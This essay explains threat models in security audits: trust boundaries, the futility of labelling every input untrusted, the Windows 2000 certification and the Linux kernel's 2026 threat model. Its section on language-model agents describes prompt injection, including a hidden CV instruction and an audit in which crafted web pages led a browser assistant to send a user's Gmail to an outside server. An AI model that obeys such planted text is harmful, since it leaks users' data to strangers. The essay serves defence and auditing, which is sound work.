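# Over-broad threat definitions in security audits: when every input is labelled untrusted

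## Threat models, trust boundaries and what an audit does with them

A security audit examines a system for weaknesses that an attacker could use. Before auditors can call anything a weakness, they need to know who the attacker is and what that person can already do. They get this from a threat model, which states what the system has to protect, who might attack it, what those people can do, and what the auditors may assume to be safe. The *threat modeling* entry from NIST, the US standards agency, defines the activity as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and defence sides of something, from a piece of data to a whole environment.

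The most troublesome part of a threat model is the list of inputs that the attacker can write. An auditor can make the list so broad that it includes everything the system reads, or leave it empty and name no attacker. Programs built on language models have made the broad list more tempting, and an example from ordinary software will help explain why.

### One flaw in two places

Suppose a program's parser, the code that turns text into data the rest of the program can use, crashes on certain malformed text. Two installations run the same faulty code. In one, the text comes from a configuration file that only the administrator can write. In the other, it comes from a network request that anyone on the internet can send.

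Only the administrator can trigger the crash through the configuration file, and the administrator can already stop the program with a command. A malformed file is most likely a typing mistake. The parser should still be fixed, but the bug gives no one new power over anyone else. A stranger who triggers the crash through a network request, however, can shut down the service for all its users as often as they like.

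Most of the vocabulary of threat modelling describes the difference between these two installations. The asset, the thing worth protecting, is the availability of the service. The attacker has the capability to send any request, but not to edit files on the machine. A trust boundary separates parties or data with less authority from those with more. Here it runs where requests enter the program, and the configuration file lies inside it. A protected action is an operation that an attacker must not be able to cause. Here that is stopping the service, and in other systems it could be sending data out or running a command. A false positive is a report of a vulnerability that the threat model rules out. An auditor who reports the configuration-file crash as a vulnerability has produced a false positive, even though the crash is real and reproducible.

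Working projects draw the line in much the same place. The *Security* policy of Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript code on servers, counts a bug in parsing the headers of incoming web requests as a vulnerability if it allows request smuggling, in which an attacker hides one request inside another. It does not count an attack that depends on modifying a configuration file, provided the documentation mentions the file. If Node.js automatically loads a file that the documentation omits, and changing the file can expose protected data, the policy counts this as a vulnerability, which a documentation update may fix. This is presumably because administrators can only guard files they know about, so documenting a file moves it to the trusted side of the boundary.

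A threat model needs to state the attacker's capabilities in some detail. In *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, a guide for people who write internet standards, Rescorla and Korver (2003) say that a threat model should identify the threats of concern and explicitly rule others out of scope. They think some threats must be ruled out because nearly every system will fall to an attacker with enough dedication and resources. Their usual model of the internet assumes that the attacker has almost complete control of the channel between two computers, and can read, delete, alter and forge messages, but has not broken into either computer. A designer who accepts this model cannot trust that a message came from the sender it names, but can trust their own machine. Rescorla and Korver also classify attacks by the access they require. Stealing a password off the network requires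 only the ability to read traffic, while some other attacks require only the ability to write to the network.

### Who can write the data, and whether the data is bad

Audits often conflate three kinds of input. All input is everything the program reads, including its configuration file. Attacker-influenced input is limited to the inputs, or parts of inputs, that a stated attacker can write or change with the access the threat model gives them. Malicious input is narrower still, covering only what somebody has actually written to do harm.

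Suppose the service with the faulty parser receives a million requests in a day, and eleven of them are attempts to crash it. All million are under attacker influence, because a stranger could have written any of them, but only the eleven are malicious. The configuration file is input that is neither under attacker influence nor malicious, although a mistake in it can also crash the program.

Untrusted input is input that the system must not rely on, because someone outside its trust boundary can write it. The label depends on who can write the data, not on whether the data is harmful. If eleven of a million requests are malicious, the other 999,989 are equally untrusted, and the parser must handle all of them safely because nothing identifies the malicious ones in advance. An auditor can establish that an input is untrusted by tracing where it comes from, whereas establishing that it is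 malicious would require judging the content of each request.

Automatic code scanners must separate input an attacker can influence from other input before they can run. CodeQL, a scanner owned by GitHub, traces data from where it enters a program to where it could do damage, such as a database query. GitHub's *Customizing library models for Go* sorts most entry points into remote ones, meaning network traffic, and local ones, which include files, command-line arguments, environment variables and database reads. CodeQL follows only the remote ones unless the user changes the setting. Hurlin (2025) explains in *Getting started with CodeQL, GitHub's declarative static analyzer for security* that this is the default because an attacker who controls the local sources already has so much control over the software that the defender has lost.

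That argument works well for the administrator's configuration file but poorly for a photo viewer, because the files on the user's disk may have come from strangers by email. GitHub lets users turn on local sources for such cases. The Node.js maintainers go further and treat the contents of any file that an application opens through Node.js as untrusted, although they trust program code that Node.js loads from the same disk. An auditor wants to know who can write the data, and whether a source is local or remote indicates this for only some programs.

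### From threat model to findings

Auditors use the threat model to decide where to look. The software auditing firm Trail of Bits (2025) begins by listing a system's components. It places a trust boundary wherever a security control separates two components, or should, and groups components that share boundaries into trust zones. The firm's *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) notes that boundaries typically fall where a person must prove their identity and permissions to gain more privilege. The auditors then pair each connection, especially one that crosses a boundary, with the kinds of people who might abuse it. A client who is unsure where to focus a code review can use the resulting scenarios to narrow it to a few components. For the faulty parser, a reviewer using this method would examine the network path first.

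One of the firm's published scenarios is much like the configuration file. In a 2023 assessment of Pacman, the program that installs software on Arch Linux, the auditors noted that someone able to set its environment variables could redirect its web traffic through a machine they chose. They added that this would be difficult because Pacman runs as root, the administrator account with full control of the system, during installations. They listed local root as the actor, so readers can see how much power the attacker needs to start with.

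The threat model also determines which findings count. Microsoft normally issues a security update for a reported Windows flaw if the flaw violates the intent of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. Otherwise, by default, it only considers fixing the flaw in a later version. An ordinary program that tampers with the kernel, the core of the operating system, crosses a security boundary, but an administrator who does the same does not, since administrators can already turn off security features and uninstall updates.

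A decision about what counts as a vulnerability applies only to the system it was made for. The Node.js maintainers trust any code a user chooses to run with Node.js, so they do not count a malicious add-on package as a vulnerability in Node.js. The same package may be disastrous for a company whose application installs it, and Node.js guidance for application developers covers such threats even though the core threat model excludes them.

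Severity depends on the same facts about access. On Microsoft's scale for Windows servers, a flaw that lets an anonymous user crash the system with one malicious packet rates Important, the second-highest grade. A flaw that lets a logged-in user crash a mail server with a particular message can rate only Moderate. The grade rises to Important again if a logged-in user can knock out a high-value asset such as a domain controller, which checks everyone's logins. Memory-corruption bugs that only administrators can reach "do not have security concerns by definition, but are still reliability issues". So the parser's crash could receive any of several grades, or none, and the auditor cannot tell which by reading the parser.

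Finally, the threat model lets auditors know when the audit is finished. Trail of Bits systematically covers each connection between components, so its auditors can tell which ones they have yet to examine. Auditors without such a list stop when the time or money runs out. A list can omit something, and systems change after the auditors leave, so the firm gives clients directions for updating the model themselves.

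### Agents, and instructions that arrive with the data

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the AI industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives a working definition of an agent as a system that pursues a goal for its user and can use outside tools to do so. In a language-model agent, a language model determines the actions. The model only takes in a sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts what comes next. Software around it, often called the harness, turns those predictions into actions.

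A user might ask an agent to summarize the day's email. The harness combines the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and the user's request into one text for the model. The model responds with a call to the tool that fetches mail. The harness runs the tool, adds the messages to the text, and gives it all back to the model to continue. This text is the model's context, and the developer, the user, and whoever sent the emails each wrote part of it.

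A database can keep commands separate from outside data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points to parameterised queries, which put outside data in a slot that the database engine never interprets as a command. Language models have no equivalent slot. Developers can mark some passages as data and train the model to give them less weight, but the underlying mechanism still doesn't distinguish data from instructions. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes the user's request and the attacker's text as "the same kind of tokens".

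Prompt injection exploits this. It is text in material an agent reads that makes the agent follow the text's author instead of its user. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line in the document telling the model to approve it. The candidate needs no access to the system beyond the ability to send in a CV. (Some writers also use the term for a user who types the hostile instructions directly.)

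Tools make the consequences worse, since a misled agent can act as well as write. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an audit of the AI company Perplexity's web browser, which has a built-in assistant. The auditors defined two main trust zones, the user's own machine and Perplexity's servers, and found that the assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching its history created paths for data between them. They then built web pages that exploited those paths. When a user asked the assistant to summarize one of these pages, it sent the user's Gmail messages to the auditors' server. The protected action was sending private data out, and the attacker's only capability was to publish a web page.

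No complete fix for prompt injection is in sight. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reports OpenAI's view that some of these attacks will probably persist. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI reports that most attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, but that one attack from 2025 worked half the time in testing. It compares spotting a well-made injection to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

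One hostile sentence anywhere in the context might redirect everything the model does next, and neither the model nor a filter can reliably find that sentence. But an auditor can read the harness's code to see where each piece of text comes from and who can write there. Someone who emails the user, for example, can write the email but not the system prompt. Calling the entire context untrusted therefore confuses what the model can tell apart with what the auditor can.

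The model's behaviour does deserve less trust once it has read a stranger's text. David C endorses a rule, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. An auditor can apply the rule only if they know which party wrote what, so after the Comet audit Trail of Bits advised developers to treat system prompts, user input and external content as separate trust levels. An auditor who marks all three untrusted has adopted a total threat model, in which the attacker may control every input, and can no longer tell the administrator's file from the stranger's request.

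## Why labelling every input untrusted, or none, gives no guidance

An auditor labels some inputs untrusted in order to handle them differently from the rest. Every input gets the label under a total threat model, and none does under an empty one, which names no attacker or assumes that nobody is hostile. In both cases the auditor handles all inputs alike, so the label gives no guidance.

### Two hundred findings

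Suppose a code scanner gives an auditor 200 findings, 10 of which an attacker could exploit, and the auditor does not know which 10. A total threat model labels every input untrusted, so filtering the findings by that label returns all 200. The label's precision, the share of labelled findings that are exploitable, is 5%. That is the same as the share among all findings, so the auditor would do just as well without the label.

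Now suppose someone traces where each input comes from and labels only the inputs a stranger can write. The label covers 40 findings, 9 of them exploitable, so precision rises to 22.5%. An auditor with time to investigate 40 findings will catch 9 exploitable flaws by following this label, compared with about 2 by picking at random. The auditor will still miss the tenth flaw, which is among the 160 unlabelled findings.

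Information theory gives a general reason why labelling everything was useless. If a label applies to a share p of cases, its entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about the label before seeing it. It is also the most information the label can give about anything else. When every case has the label, p is 1. The first term is then zero because log 1 is zero, and the second is zero because 1 − p is zero (by convention, 0 × log 0 is zero). When no case has the label, p is 0 and the sum is again zero. So if a threat model labels everything or nothing untrusted, the label gives no information about which findings are exploitable.

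The label on 40 findings has p = 0.2 and an entropy of 0.72 bits, which is the upper limit on the information it can give about exploitability. The actual amount is the auditor's uncertainty before seeing the label minus the average uncertainty afterwards. Beforehand, each finding has a 5% chance of being exploitable, which is 0.2864 bits of uncertainty by the same formula. Afterwards, the uncertainty is 0.769 bits for a labelled finding and 0.055 for an unlabelled one, an average of 0.1976 when weighted by group size. The label therefore provides about 0.089 bits, a little under a third of the initial uncertainty. Labelling 40 findings at random would give the same 0.72 bits of entropy but typically almost no information about exploitability, so a label is informative only if it varies with exploitability.

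Real lists of flaws are much longer than 200. The French technology site Clubic reports in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) that the security firm VulnCheck has counted more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities since January, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck credits AI-assisted searching for most of them. Attackers exploit about 1.4%, a share that has held steady. Other trackers count slightly differently. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, gives VulnCheck's total as 100,222 and another tally as 97,664. For 2025, CyberScoop reports that VulnCheck counted 422 exploited vulnerabilities out of more than 40,000, or about 1%. The share is similar for flaws found with AI, at 14 out of 1,061, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

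The 1.4% covers only flaws known to have been exploited, and many others may be exploitable, so it doesn't quite correspond to the invented 5%. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, also does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, because more organisations can now issue vulnerability numbers, which inflates the published count for reasons unrelated to attacks. Still, marking all 100,000 as urgent does not make the dangerous ones easier to find.

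According to Clubic, the US cybersecurity agency CISA dropped its fixed repair deadlines in June 2026. It now wants organisations to start with flaws that attackers are exploiting and flaws on internet-facing machines, instead of relying on a severity score alone. The second criterion resembles the distinction between the parser that reads network requests and the one that reads the administrator's file.

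### A rule that forbids everything

Auditors often pair the untrusted label with the rule that no untrusted input may influence a protected action. This is sensible as long as some inputs are trusted.

Suppose a user asks an agent that reads her email to send her manager a summary of the week's messages. Sending data out is a protected action. Her request, the address book and the messages all influence it, because they determine whether the agent sends anything, to what address, and with what content. If all three are untrusted, the agent may not send the email. It also may not send any other email that someone requests, because every request is an input.

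Suppose an agent's threat model labels every input untrusted. To ship the product, one developer makes an exception for the user's request and another exempts the address book. Some months later the scheduling feature stops working, and a third developer exempts calendar invitations, which anyone who knows the user's address can send. The threat model hasn't changed, but the classification the program enforces is now a list of exceptions that nobody has written down in one place. An auditor who compares the code with the threat model will find three violations, but nothing in the threat model shows that the calendar exception is worse than the other two, even though it is the only one that lets a stranger cause the agent to act.

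This is a prediction about how teams behave, and the evidence for it is indirect. One example is the advice to use a different password for every account, which Herley (2016) examines in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. Someone with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords would have to remember 4,525 random bits, 4,000 for the passwords and 525 for matching them to accounts. This is equivalent to memorising the first 1,362 places of π. Herley adds that most users who face long, unranked lists of security advice appear to stop paying attention. They still have passwords, so they presumably follow their own version of the rules, which no security team has reviewed.

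### What the attacker gains

A team might skip the rule and use the capability test to decide whether each finding matters. The auditor lists what the attacker can do with the access the threat model gives them, then what they can do after exploiting the bug. The finding counts only if the bug lets the attacker do something they couldn't already do.

Microsoft engineers have applied this test in public for years. Microsoft's *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2013) discusses a report that creating a file with a certain name in a certain directory could force a machine to restart. The company promised a fix but did not accept the bug as a vulnerability, because only administrators can write to that directory. A 2024 entry with the same title discusses a report that an attacker could run code inside another program by changing a value in its memory. The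 demonstration began by opening that program with full access, which already lets an attacker run code inside it. Such reports are common enough that Raymond Chen (2026), who writes the series, wrote one up without noticing that he had covered the same mistake before.

The Linux kernel's developers exclude bugs that only someone with excessive privileges can trigger, on similar grounds. The test also applies to web pages. The owner of a shop's checkout page already receives the card numbers that customers type there, so tricking an agent into typing one gives the owner nothing new.

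To apply the test, the auditor needs a list of what the attacker can already do, and a total threat model makes that list far too long. An administrator's commands are input, so an attacker who can write every input can already stop the service, read the data and install software without using a bug. The test, applied strictly, then rejects all 200 findings. An auditor who finds this absurd will probably drop the test and report every crash that input can cause, since all input is untrusted. Two auditors could therefore both read the same total threat model correctly, with one reporting nothing and the other reporting every crash.

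Some programs, such as image-decoding libraries, can treat all their input as hostile without this trouble. No image is supposed to run commands, so if one does, its author has gained an ability they didn't have before, and the finding counts as a vulnerability. This works because none of the library's inputs carries any authority. The program that calls the library and the machine's administrator are outside the library and still trusted. A language-model agent is different because its input includes the user's request, which is supposed to cause protected actions.

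### A certificate for friendly users

If a threat model has no attacker, nobody can gain anything from a bug, so no finding counts as a vulnerability and every system passes. People rarely publish a completely empty threat model, but the one behind a well-known certificate for Windows 2000 came close.

The certificate followed the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security. Evaluators can check a product against a protection profile, a common set of requirements for one type of product. They also assign an assurance level from 1 to 7, which expresses how confident a buyer can be that the product meets its requirements. Windows 2000 received level 4 in October 2002. Microsoft (2002) announced this as the result of a multiyear, multimillion-dollar commitment, and quoted Richard Clarke, who chaired the president's board on protecting critical infrastructure, as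 saying that the certificate gave customers "a higher level of assurance".

The requirements came from the *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, wrote for "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community". The agency said that the profile was not for places facing determined attacks by hostile and well-funded people. The section on threats lists none, because the agency derived its objectives from organisational policies. The profile assumes that administrators are neither careless nor hostile and that authorised users cooperate. It also assumes that any other system on the network has the same management and security policy, which rules out the internet.

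Jonathan Shapiro, an operating-system researcher at Johns Hopkins University, put this more bluntly. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, he read the profile as a warning to buyers not to connect the machine to the internet, run email, or install software unless they completely trusted its developer. He thought an assurance level meant nothing to a buyer who did not know the requirements behind it. An expert's assurance that a program will reliably paint the screen red does not help a buyer who needs it painted black. He concluded that Microsoft had spent millions of dollars to show, with reasonable confidence, that Windows 2000 met an inadequate set of requirements. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, was tired of seeing this critique cited, but agreed that readers often overstate what the criteria and an assurance level show about a product's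 security.

Shapiro acknowledged that the profile Microsoft chose was the most complete one then available for operating systems, and that commercial Unix-based systems were no better in this respect. Microsoft's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002), which sets out what the evaluators were to check, also lists nine threats, where the profile lists none. They include a fake login screen that collects passwords and an unauthorised user who tampers with the audit log. But Microsoft kept the profile's assumptions about cooperative users and a single management. The assumption of cooperative users is hard to reconcile with NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002). That report, from the US body that oversees these evaluations, describes a relatively benign environment in which users are nevertheless not expected to be trustworthy and may try to get around the controls.

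A product with no passwords or access controls would have failed this evaluation, so the certificate was some evidence of protection from nosy colleagues. It was very little evidence of protection from strangers, because the evaluators had assumed there were none on the network. A flaw that let anyone on the internet take over a Windows 2000 machine would not have contradicted the certificate.

### Is it safer to assume the worst?

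Windows 2000 might seem to support trusting no input at all, which would avoid the mistake of the auditor in the invented example, who missed an exploitable flaw by relying on a label. A team that can investigate and fix all 200 findings doesn't need a label and should fix them all, but many teams don't have the capacity. According to Clubic, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, closed its reward scheme for bug reports in January 2026 because AI-generated reports were overwhelming his team. A team that has time for only 40 findings and regards all 200 as equally suspect will leave about eight exploitable flaws in place, compared with one for the team that used the narrower label.

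Such assumptions are also hard to correct. Herley starts from the fact that a break-in shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because an attack may still come. Nobody can therefore refute the claim that a given defence is necessary, since that would require showing that a system without it is secure. Herley says he has used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but by his own argument this does not refute the advice to use longer ones. New attacks can add to the list of necessary defences, but nothing can remove a defence from it, and there is no good way to rank those already listed.

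Assumptions about attackers are lopsided in the same way. If a team wrongly assumes that attackers cannot write the configuration file, a successful attack may reveal the mistake. If the team wrongly assumes that they can, no event will reveal the mistake, and the team will go on guarding the file indefinitely. A total threat model consists entirely of assumptions about what attackers can do, so experience cannot show that any of them was excessive.

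This does not mean that a team should trust more inputs and wait for a successful attack to correct it, since such an attack is harmful. Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a defence should make a visible difference, so that seeing no difference would count against it. He gives "a sufficiently motivated attacker" as an example of a condition that is too elastic, because however long a system goes without a break-in, someone can reply that no attacker has yet been motivated enough. "An attacker who may control any input" is similarly elastic. If the attacker is instead defined as "someone who can send web requests but cannot log in", an auditor can check whether exploiting a finding requires a login.

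Herley is writing about defensive measures, and labelling inputs is slightly different. His argument also counts against careful threat models to some extent. He concludes that an attack can show that security goals derived from threat modelling are insufficient, but nothing can show that they are unnecessary. So a team with a well-bounded threat model may still be guarding something that doesn't need protection. Stating the boundary at least lets other people see the assumption and argue with it.

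### Attackers who surprise us

Another reason to trust nothing is that attackers keep doing things that defenders considered impossible. Some security writers define security with this in mind. Herley quotes one of them, Schneider, who says a secure system must defend against all possible attacks, including those the defender doesn't know about.

A threat model can put no limit on the attacker's skill and still limit the access the attacker starts with. For the parser that reads network requests, the team can assume that the stranger has read the source code, can send any sequence of bytes, and can keep trying indefinitely, but cannot edit the configuration file. The threat model then covers any new way to crash the parser with a request, even one that would surprise the developers. Rescorla and Korver's internet attacker, who controls the messages but not the computers, is limited in the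 same way.

The threat model does not cover an attacker who finds a way to write the configuration file. If that happens, the model was wrong, and the team can tell which sentence to change. A team worried about this in advance can also write a second scenario, in which the attacker can write the file, and ask what should still be safe. Perhaps the attacker could stop the service but should not be able to read customers' passwords. This scenario is useful because the attacker has gained one specific ability, so the auditor can ask what else a bug would add. If the attacker were assumed to have no limits, a bug could add nothing.

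### Zero trust

"Zero trust" is a way of running an organisation's network, although the phrase sounds like an endorsement of the total threat model. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) set it out for NIST in *Zero Trust Architecture*. Older designs checked people at the edge of the network and then gave them broad access inside it, so an attacker who got past the edge could move around freely. Rose and colleagues tell organisations to assume that an attacker is already inside, and not to trust a device or an account merely because it is on the office network or the organisation owns it.

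The system still has to let people in. A program called the policy engine decides whether to allow each request to use a resource, based on who is asking, the condition of their device and what they want to reach. An employee on an up-to-date laptop may get access to the calendar but not the personnel database, and a visitor may get only an internet connection. A threat model that labels every input untrusted provides no basis for these distinctions.

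The design also keeps some trust. Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint counts as trusted in the boarding area. They want organisations to make that area as small as possible, not to abolish it. The policy engine and the component that carries out its decisions must both be reliable. An attacker who took over the second component could open access that the organisation would never have approved, so they want administrators to log every change to its configuration and make the changes open to audit. They also consider the extreme case of cutting a resource off from the network and allowing access only from a connected terminal, but judge this too restrictive in most cases because it could prevent people from doing their work.

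### A line in the wrong place

None of these arguments shows where the line between trusted and untrusted input belongs. In the example of the 200 findings, a team that traces its inputs badly might label 40 findings, none of them exploitable. This label covers some findings but not all, and its entropy is 0.72 bits, the same as the good label's. It also carries about 0.017 bits of information, since all ten exploitable flaws must be among the other 160 findings. But a team that believes the label will spend its time on 40 harmless findings and miss all ten exploitable flaws, a worse result than it could expect from picking 40 findings at random.

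The NSA's profile does draw a line of this sort, clearly and in public. An organisation with friendly users and a closed network could have relied on it. But the line was in the wrong place for anyone who connected Windows 2000 to the internet, and calculating entropy would not have revealed that.

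## The Linux kernel: stating which bugs are security bugs

In May 2026, the developers of the Linux kernel published a threat model to show people who report bugs which ones count as security bugs. Linux runs most web servers and, as part of Android, most phones. Anyone who finds a dangerous flaw in the kernel can write to a private mailing list, where a small security team arranges a fix before attackers learn of the problem.

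By the spring of 2026 the list was overloaded. Willy Tarreau, a longtime maintainer of the kernel's stable releases, said in March that the list was getting five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. Most of the reports described real bugs, but many were duplicates, because researchers were running similar AI tools on the same code and could not see each other's reports on the private list. In May Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable".

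Tarreau (2026) wrote in *Documentation*, the patch that introduced the kernel's threat model, that most bugs sent to the security team were ordinary ones, which reporters had misclassified because they did not know what the kernel is supposed to protect against. He gave no percentage. Most of the reports could still be sound, since a crash caused by an administrator's malformed configuration file is a real bug too. But handling such a bug in private does some harm, because fewer people review the fix and may miss a legitimate use that it breaks, and they can test it on fewer machines.

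Tarreau reserves the private list for urgent bugs that are easy to exploit, threaten many users, and give an attacker a capability they should not have on a correctly configured production system. A bug can therefore pass the capability test and be a vulnerability, but not be urgent enough for the list. Reporters who are unsure should write privately, because the team would rather sort through a borderline report than miss a real vulnerability.

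Tarreau's first attempt, in April, was a single long paragraph of exclusions. In the mailing-list thread that Obenour later joined (2026, *Documentation*), Greg Kroah-Hartman, another stable maintainer, suggested a separate file that the developers of each part of the kernel could add to. Tarreau feared that nobody would open a second file. Kroah-Hartman replied that AI tools are good at following links, and Tarreau asked him not to forget "the minority of humble humans still sending honest reports". Tarreau wrote the first full draft in three hours on 1 May. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, wanted it published quickly in the hope that some bug reporters might read it. Torvalds merged the finished document two weeks after the draft (*History log of /linux/Documentation/process/threat-model.rst*).

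### What the kernel should protect

*The Linux Kernel threat model*, in its current version in the kernel documentation, lists two main protections. One is isolation between users. On a machine with several ordinary accounts, each user can keep their files, programs' memory and network traffic private from the others.

The other protection concerns capabilities, which are parts of the administrator's power that the administrator can grant separately. CAP_NET_ADMIN, for instance, lets a user change the network settings, and users without it may not change those settings or intercept or forge other people's traffic. A user with no elevated capabilities may not change the kernel's memory or configuration, grant capabilities they lack, or crash or hang the machine.

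An auditor can check whether a finding breaks one of these promises. A bug that lets an ordinary user crash the machine does, but one that lets root crash it by writing to a privileged device does not.

An auditor should not dismiss a bug merely because it requires an administrator's capability. Many systems let ordinary users create a user namespace, an enclosed environment in which they hold every capability but still may not load code into the kernel or change the clock for everyone else. If a user can exploit the bug from inside a namespace to escape its restrictions, it is a vulnerability, but actions that stay within those restrictions don't count as one. Khan (2026), reviewing the draft in *Documentation*, found this rule hard to follow, and Tarreau reworded it and added examples.

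The developers also state that they assume hardware follows its specification, so the processor keeps programs' memory separate and devices return values within their documented ranges. If a processor flaw breaks this isolation, the developers usually try to reduce the damage, but they do not guarantee success. They also assume that an administrator has authority over the machine and may delegate some of it, so a user who reads debugging data with the administrator's permission has not breached security. Distributions, which package the kernel with other software for users, have their own threat models and default settings.

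### Vulnerabilities and weaknesses

Tarreau distinguishes vulnerabilities from weaknesses, which are bugs that let an attacker break one promise only after breaking another. For example, the kernel loads its code at a random place in memory so that an attacker who can corrupt memory does not know which address to target. A bug that reveals the address removes this protection, so the developers want to hear about it and fix it. They do not count it as a vulnerability because the address is useless to an attacker who has no way to corrupt memory.

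Attackers often combine several bugs. At least one bug in such a combination counts as a vulnerability, not just a weakness, because the attack has to break some promise first, and the bug that allows this does not depend on an earlier breach. The exception is when that bug belongs to a class that the developers have excluded for another reason.

The kernel documentation excludes eight classes of bugs. It gives most of the reasons below, but the reason for physical access is an inference from its assumptions about hardware.

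| Class | Example | Reason for excluding it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A bug that affects only an outdated kernel | Administrators are responsible for updating their systems |
| Excess of initial privileges | Root crashes the kernel through a privileged device | Root already has the power to stop the machine |
| Out of production use | An attacker guesses port numbers, but only on a silent laboratory machine | The attack would fail, or someone would notice it, on a real system |
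| Hardening failures | An attacker gets around memory randomisation but can do nothing with the result | An extra layer of defence has failed, but no promise has |
| Random information leaks | A few leftover bytes appear in the padding of a data structure | The attacker cannot choose what leaks |
| Non-conforming devices and media | A corrupted disk crashes the kernel | Developers write drivers for devices and media that follow a specification |
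| Physical access | Someone attaches specialised equipment to read the machine's memory | The kernel relies on its hardware, unless the administrator has set up a defence such as an IOMMU, which limits the memory a device can reach |
| Functional and performance regressions | One user slows the machine down because nobody set a limit | The administrator can prevent this with permissions and limits |

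Developers still want reports of bugs in all these classes and will fix the bugs where they reasonably can, but they handle the reports in public, as ordinary bugs.

The promises and the exclusions do not fit together perfectly. Safin (2026), in *Documentation*, pointed out that an ordinary user is not supposed to be able to make the machine unresponsive by exhausting its resources, yet on a typical installation anyone can do so with a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself. Safin suggested promising this protection only where the administrator has set limits. Kroah-Hartman, signing as Greg KH (2026), replied in *Documentation* that fork bombs were a problem for distributions and added, "be reasonable please, this isn't a legal document". But he confirmed that if an unprivileged program can crash the system, that is a security bug. He wanted the document to stop the many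 reports that were obviously wrong, and expected to judge harder cases one at a time.

That is a sensible aim for a team with dozens of reports a week. But two careful readers could still disagree about fork bombs, because the current text still contains both the promise of availability and the exclusion for anything that limits would prevent. People who already know the kernel will probably guess what Kroah-Hartman means by "reasonable", but an outside auditor, or an AI tool that takes the wording literally, may not.

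### A disk from a stranger

The exclusion for corrupted disks depends on who chooses the disk. To use a disk or USB stick, the kernel must mount it, which means reading the structures that record where each file is and making the files available. Someone who writes a filesystem image (the complete contents of a disk) by hand can put invalid data in these structures and perhaps crash the kernel or corrupt its memory. The developers do not count this as a vulnerability, because mounting is a privileged operation and administrators are responsible for what they mount.

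This makes sense for a server in a locked room, where the administrator decides whether to mount a disk. An attacker who could make that decision would already have the administrator's power.

Many desktop systems mount a USB stick as soon as someone plugs it in. Whoever prepared the stick, possibly a stranger, can write every byte of its filesystem image and needs no account on the machine. The software that mounts the stick has the necessary privilege, but nobody with authority has decided to trust that particular stick. Under the capability test, a crash caused by the image is therefore a vulnerability in the desktop system, because it lets someone who could only hand over a stick stop the machine.

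In the mailing-list discussion *Unprivileged filesystem mounts*, a kernel developer describes automatic mounting as the underlying policy problem, because it exposes the most privileged code on the machine to a malicious image before the user can decide whether to trust the device. Another participant had argued that users need to open disks from strangers, and that making this safe is the only real solution. The developer replied that kernel developers cannot guarantee safety for existing filesystems, since nobody can detect every malicious change without cryptographic verification.

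LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, puts the number of Linux filesystems that can withstand a maliciously corrupted image "quite close to zero". Many filesystems can detect accidental damage with checksums, short values computed from the data that no longer match if the data changes, but an attacker can compute new checksums for the altered data. In *Unprivileged filesystem mounts*, Dave Chinner describes a related case in which an attacker replaces the contents of an unencrypted disk while the machine is off. The new contents pass verification at the next start, and he says a filesystem cannot defend against this.

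These are good reasons for the developers not to promise safety, but the attack can still do harm. A distribution that mounts USB sticks automatically has to deal with it some other way, such as asking the user first or refusing to mount the least robust filesystems. An auditor of the distribution should therefore report a crafted image that crashes the machine, even though an auditor of the kernel should file it as an ordinary bug.

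The argument from the administrator's power also doesn't fully hold on machines that run the kernel in lockdown, a mode meant to stop even root from running unapproved code inside it. On such a machine, a crafted image could give root a power it doesn't already have, but the threat model makes no exception for lockdown. LWN reports one participant's view that a locked-down kernel should refuse to use any filesystem driver that is not secure against malicious images, just as it refuses unsigned kernel code.

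### A keyboard that isn't a keyboard

A USB device identifies itself to the computer, and the kernel chooses a driver based on that. An attacker can build a device that poses as a different one and then sends values that no genuine product would send. To attack a desktop this way, they need brief physical access to it or a user who will plug in what looks like an ordinary USB stick.

Tarreau holds that the kernel trusts the hardware it runs on, so a bug that only a fake device can trigger is an ordinary bug. Kroah-Hartman said in the *Documentation* discussion that people who worry about hostile devices should send patches, and that only Android did so. Tarreau replied that the developers still wanted reports of these bugs, but not on the security list.

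Demi Marie Obenour objected that Android was not the only system that defends against malicious USB devices. Chrome OS, Google's system for laptops, does too, and the program USBGuard exists to stop unauthorised devices from compromising a machine. Obenour believed the same was true of Qubes OS, which isolates programs in separate virtual machines, and copied in its developers to check. She added that real attackers break into the kernel over USB, including with tools from Cellebrite, which sells phone-unlocking equipment to police forces. USBGuard can refuse to connect a device to a driver, but this helps only if the device cannot harm the kernel without one.

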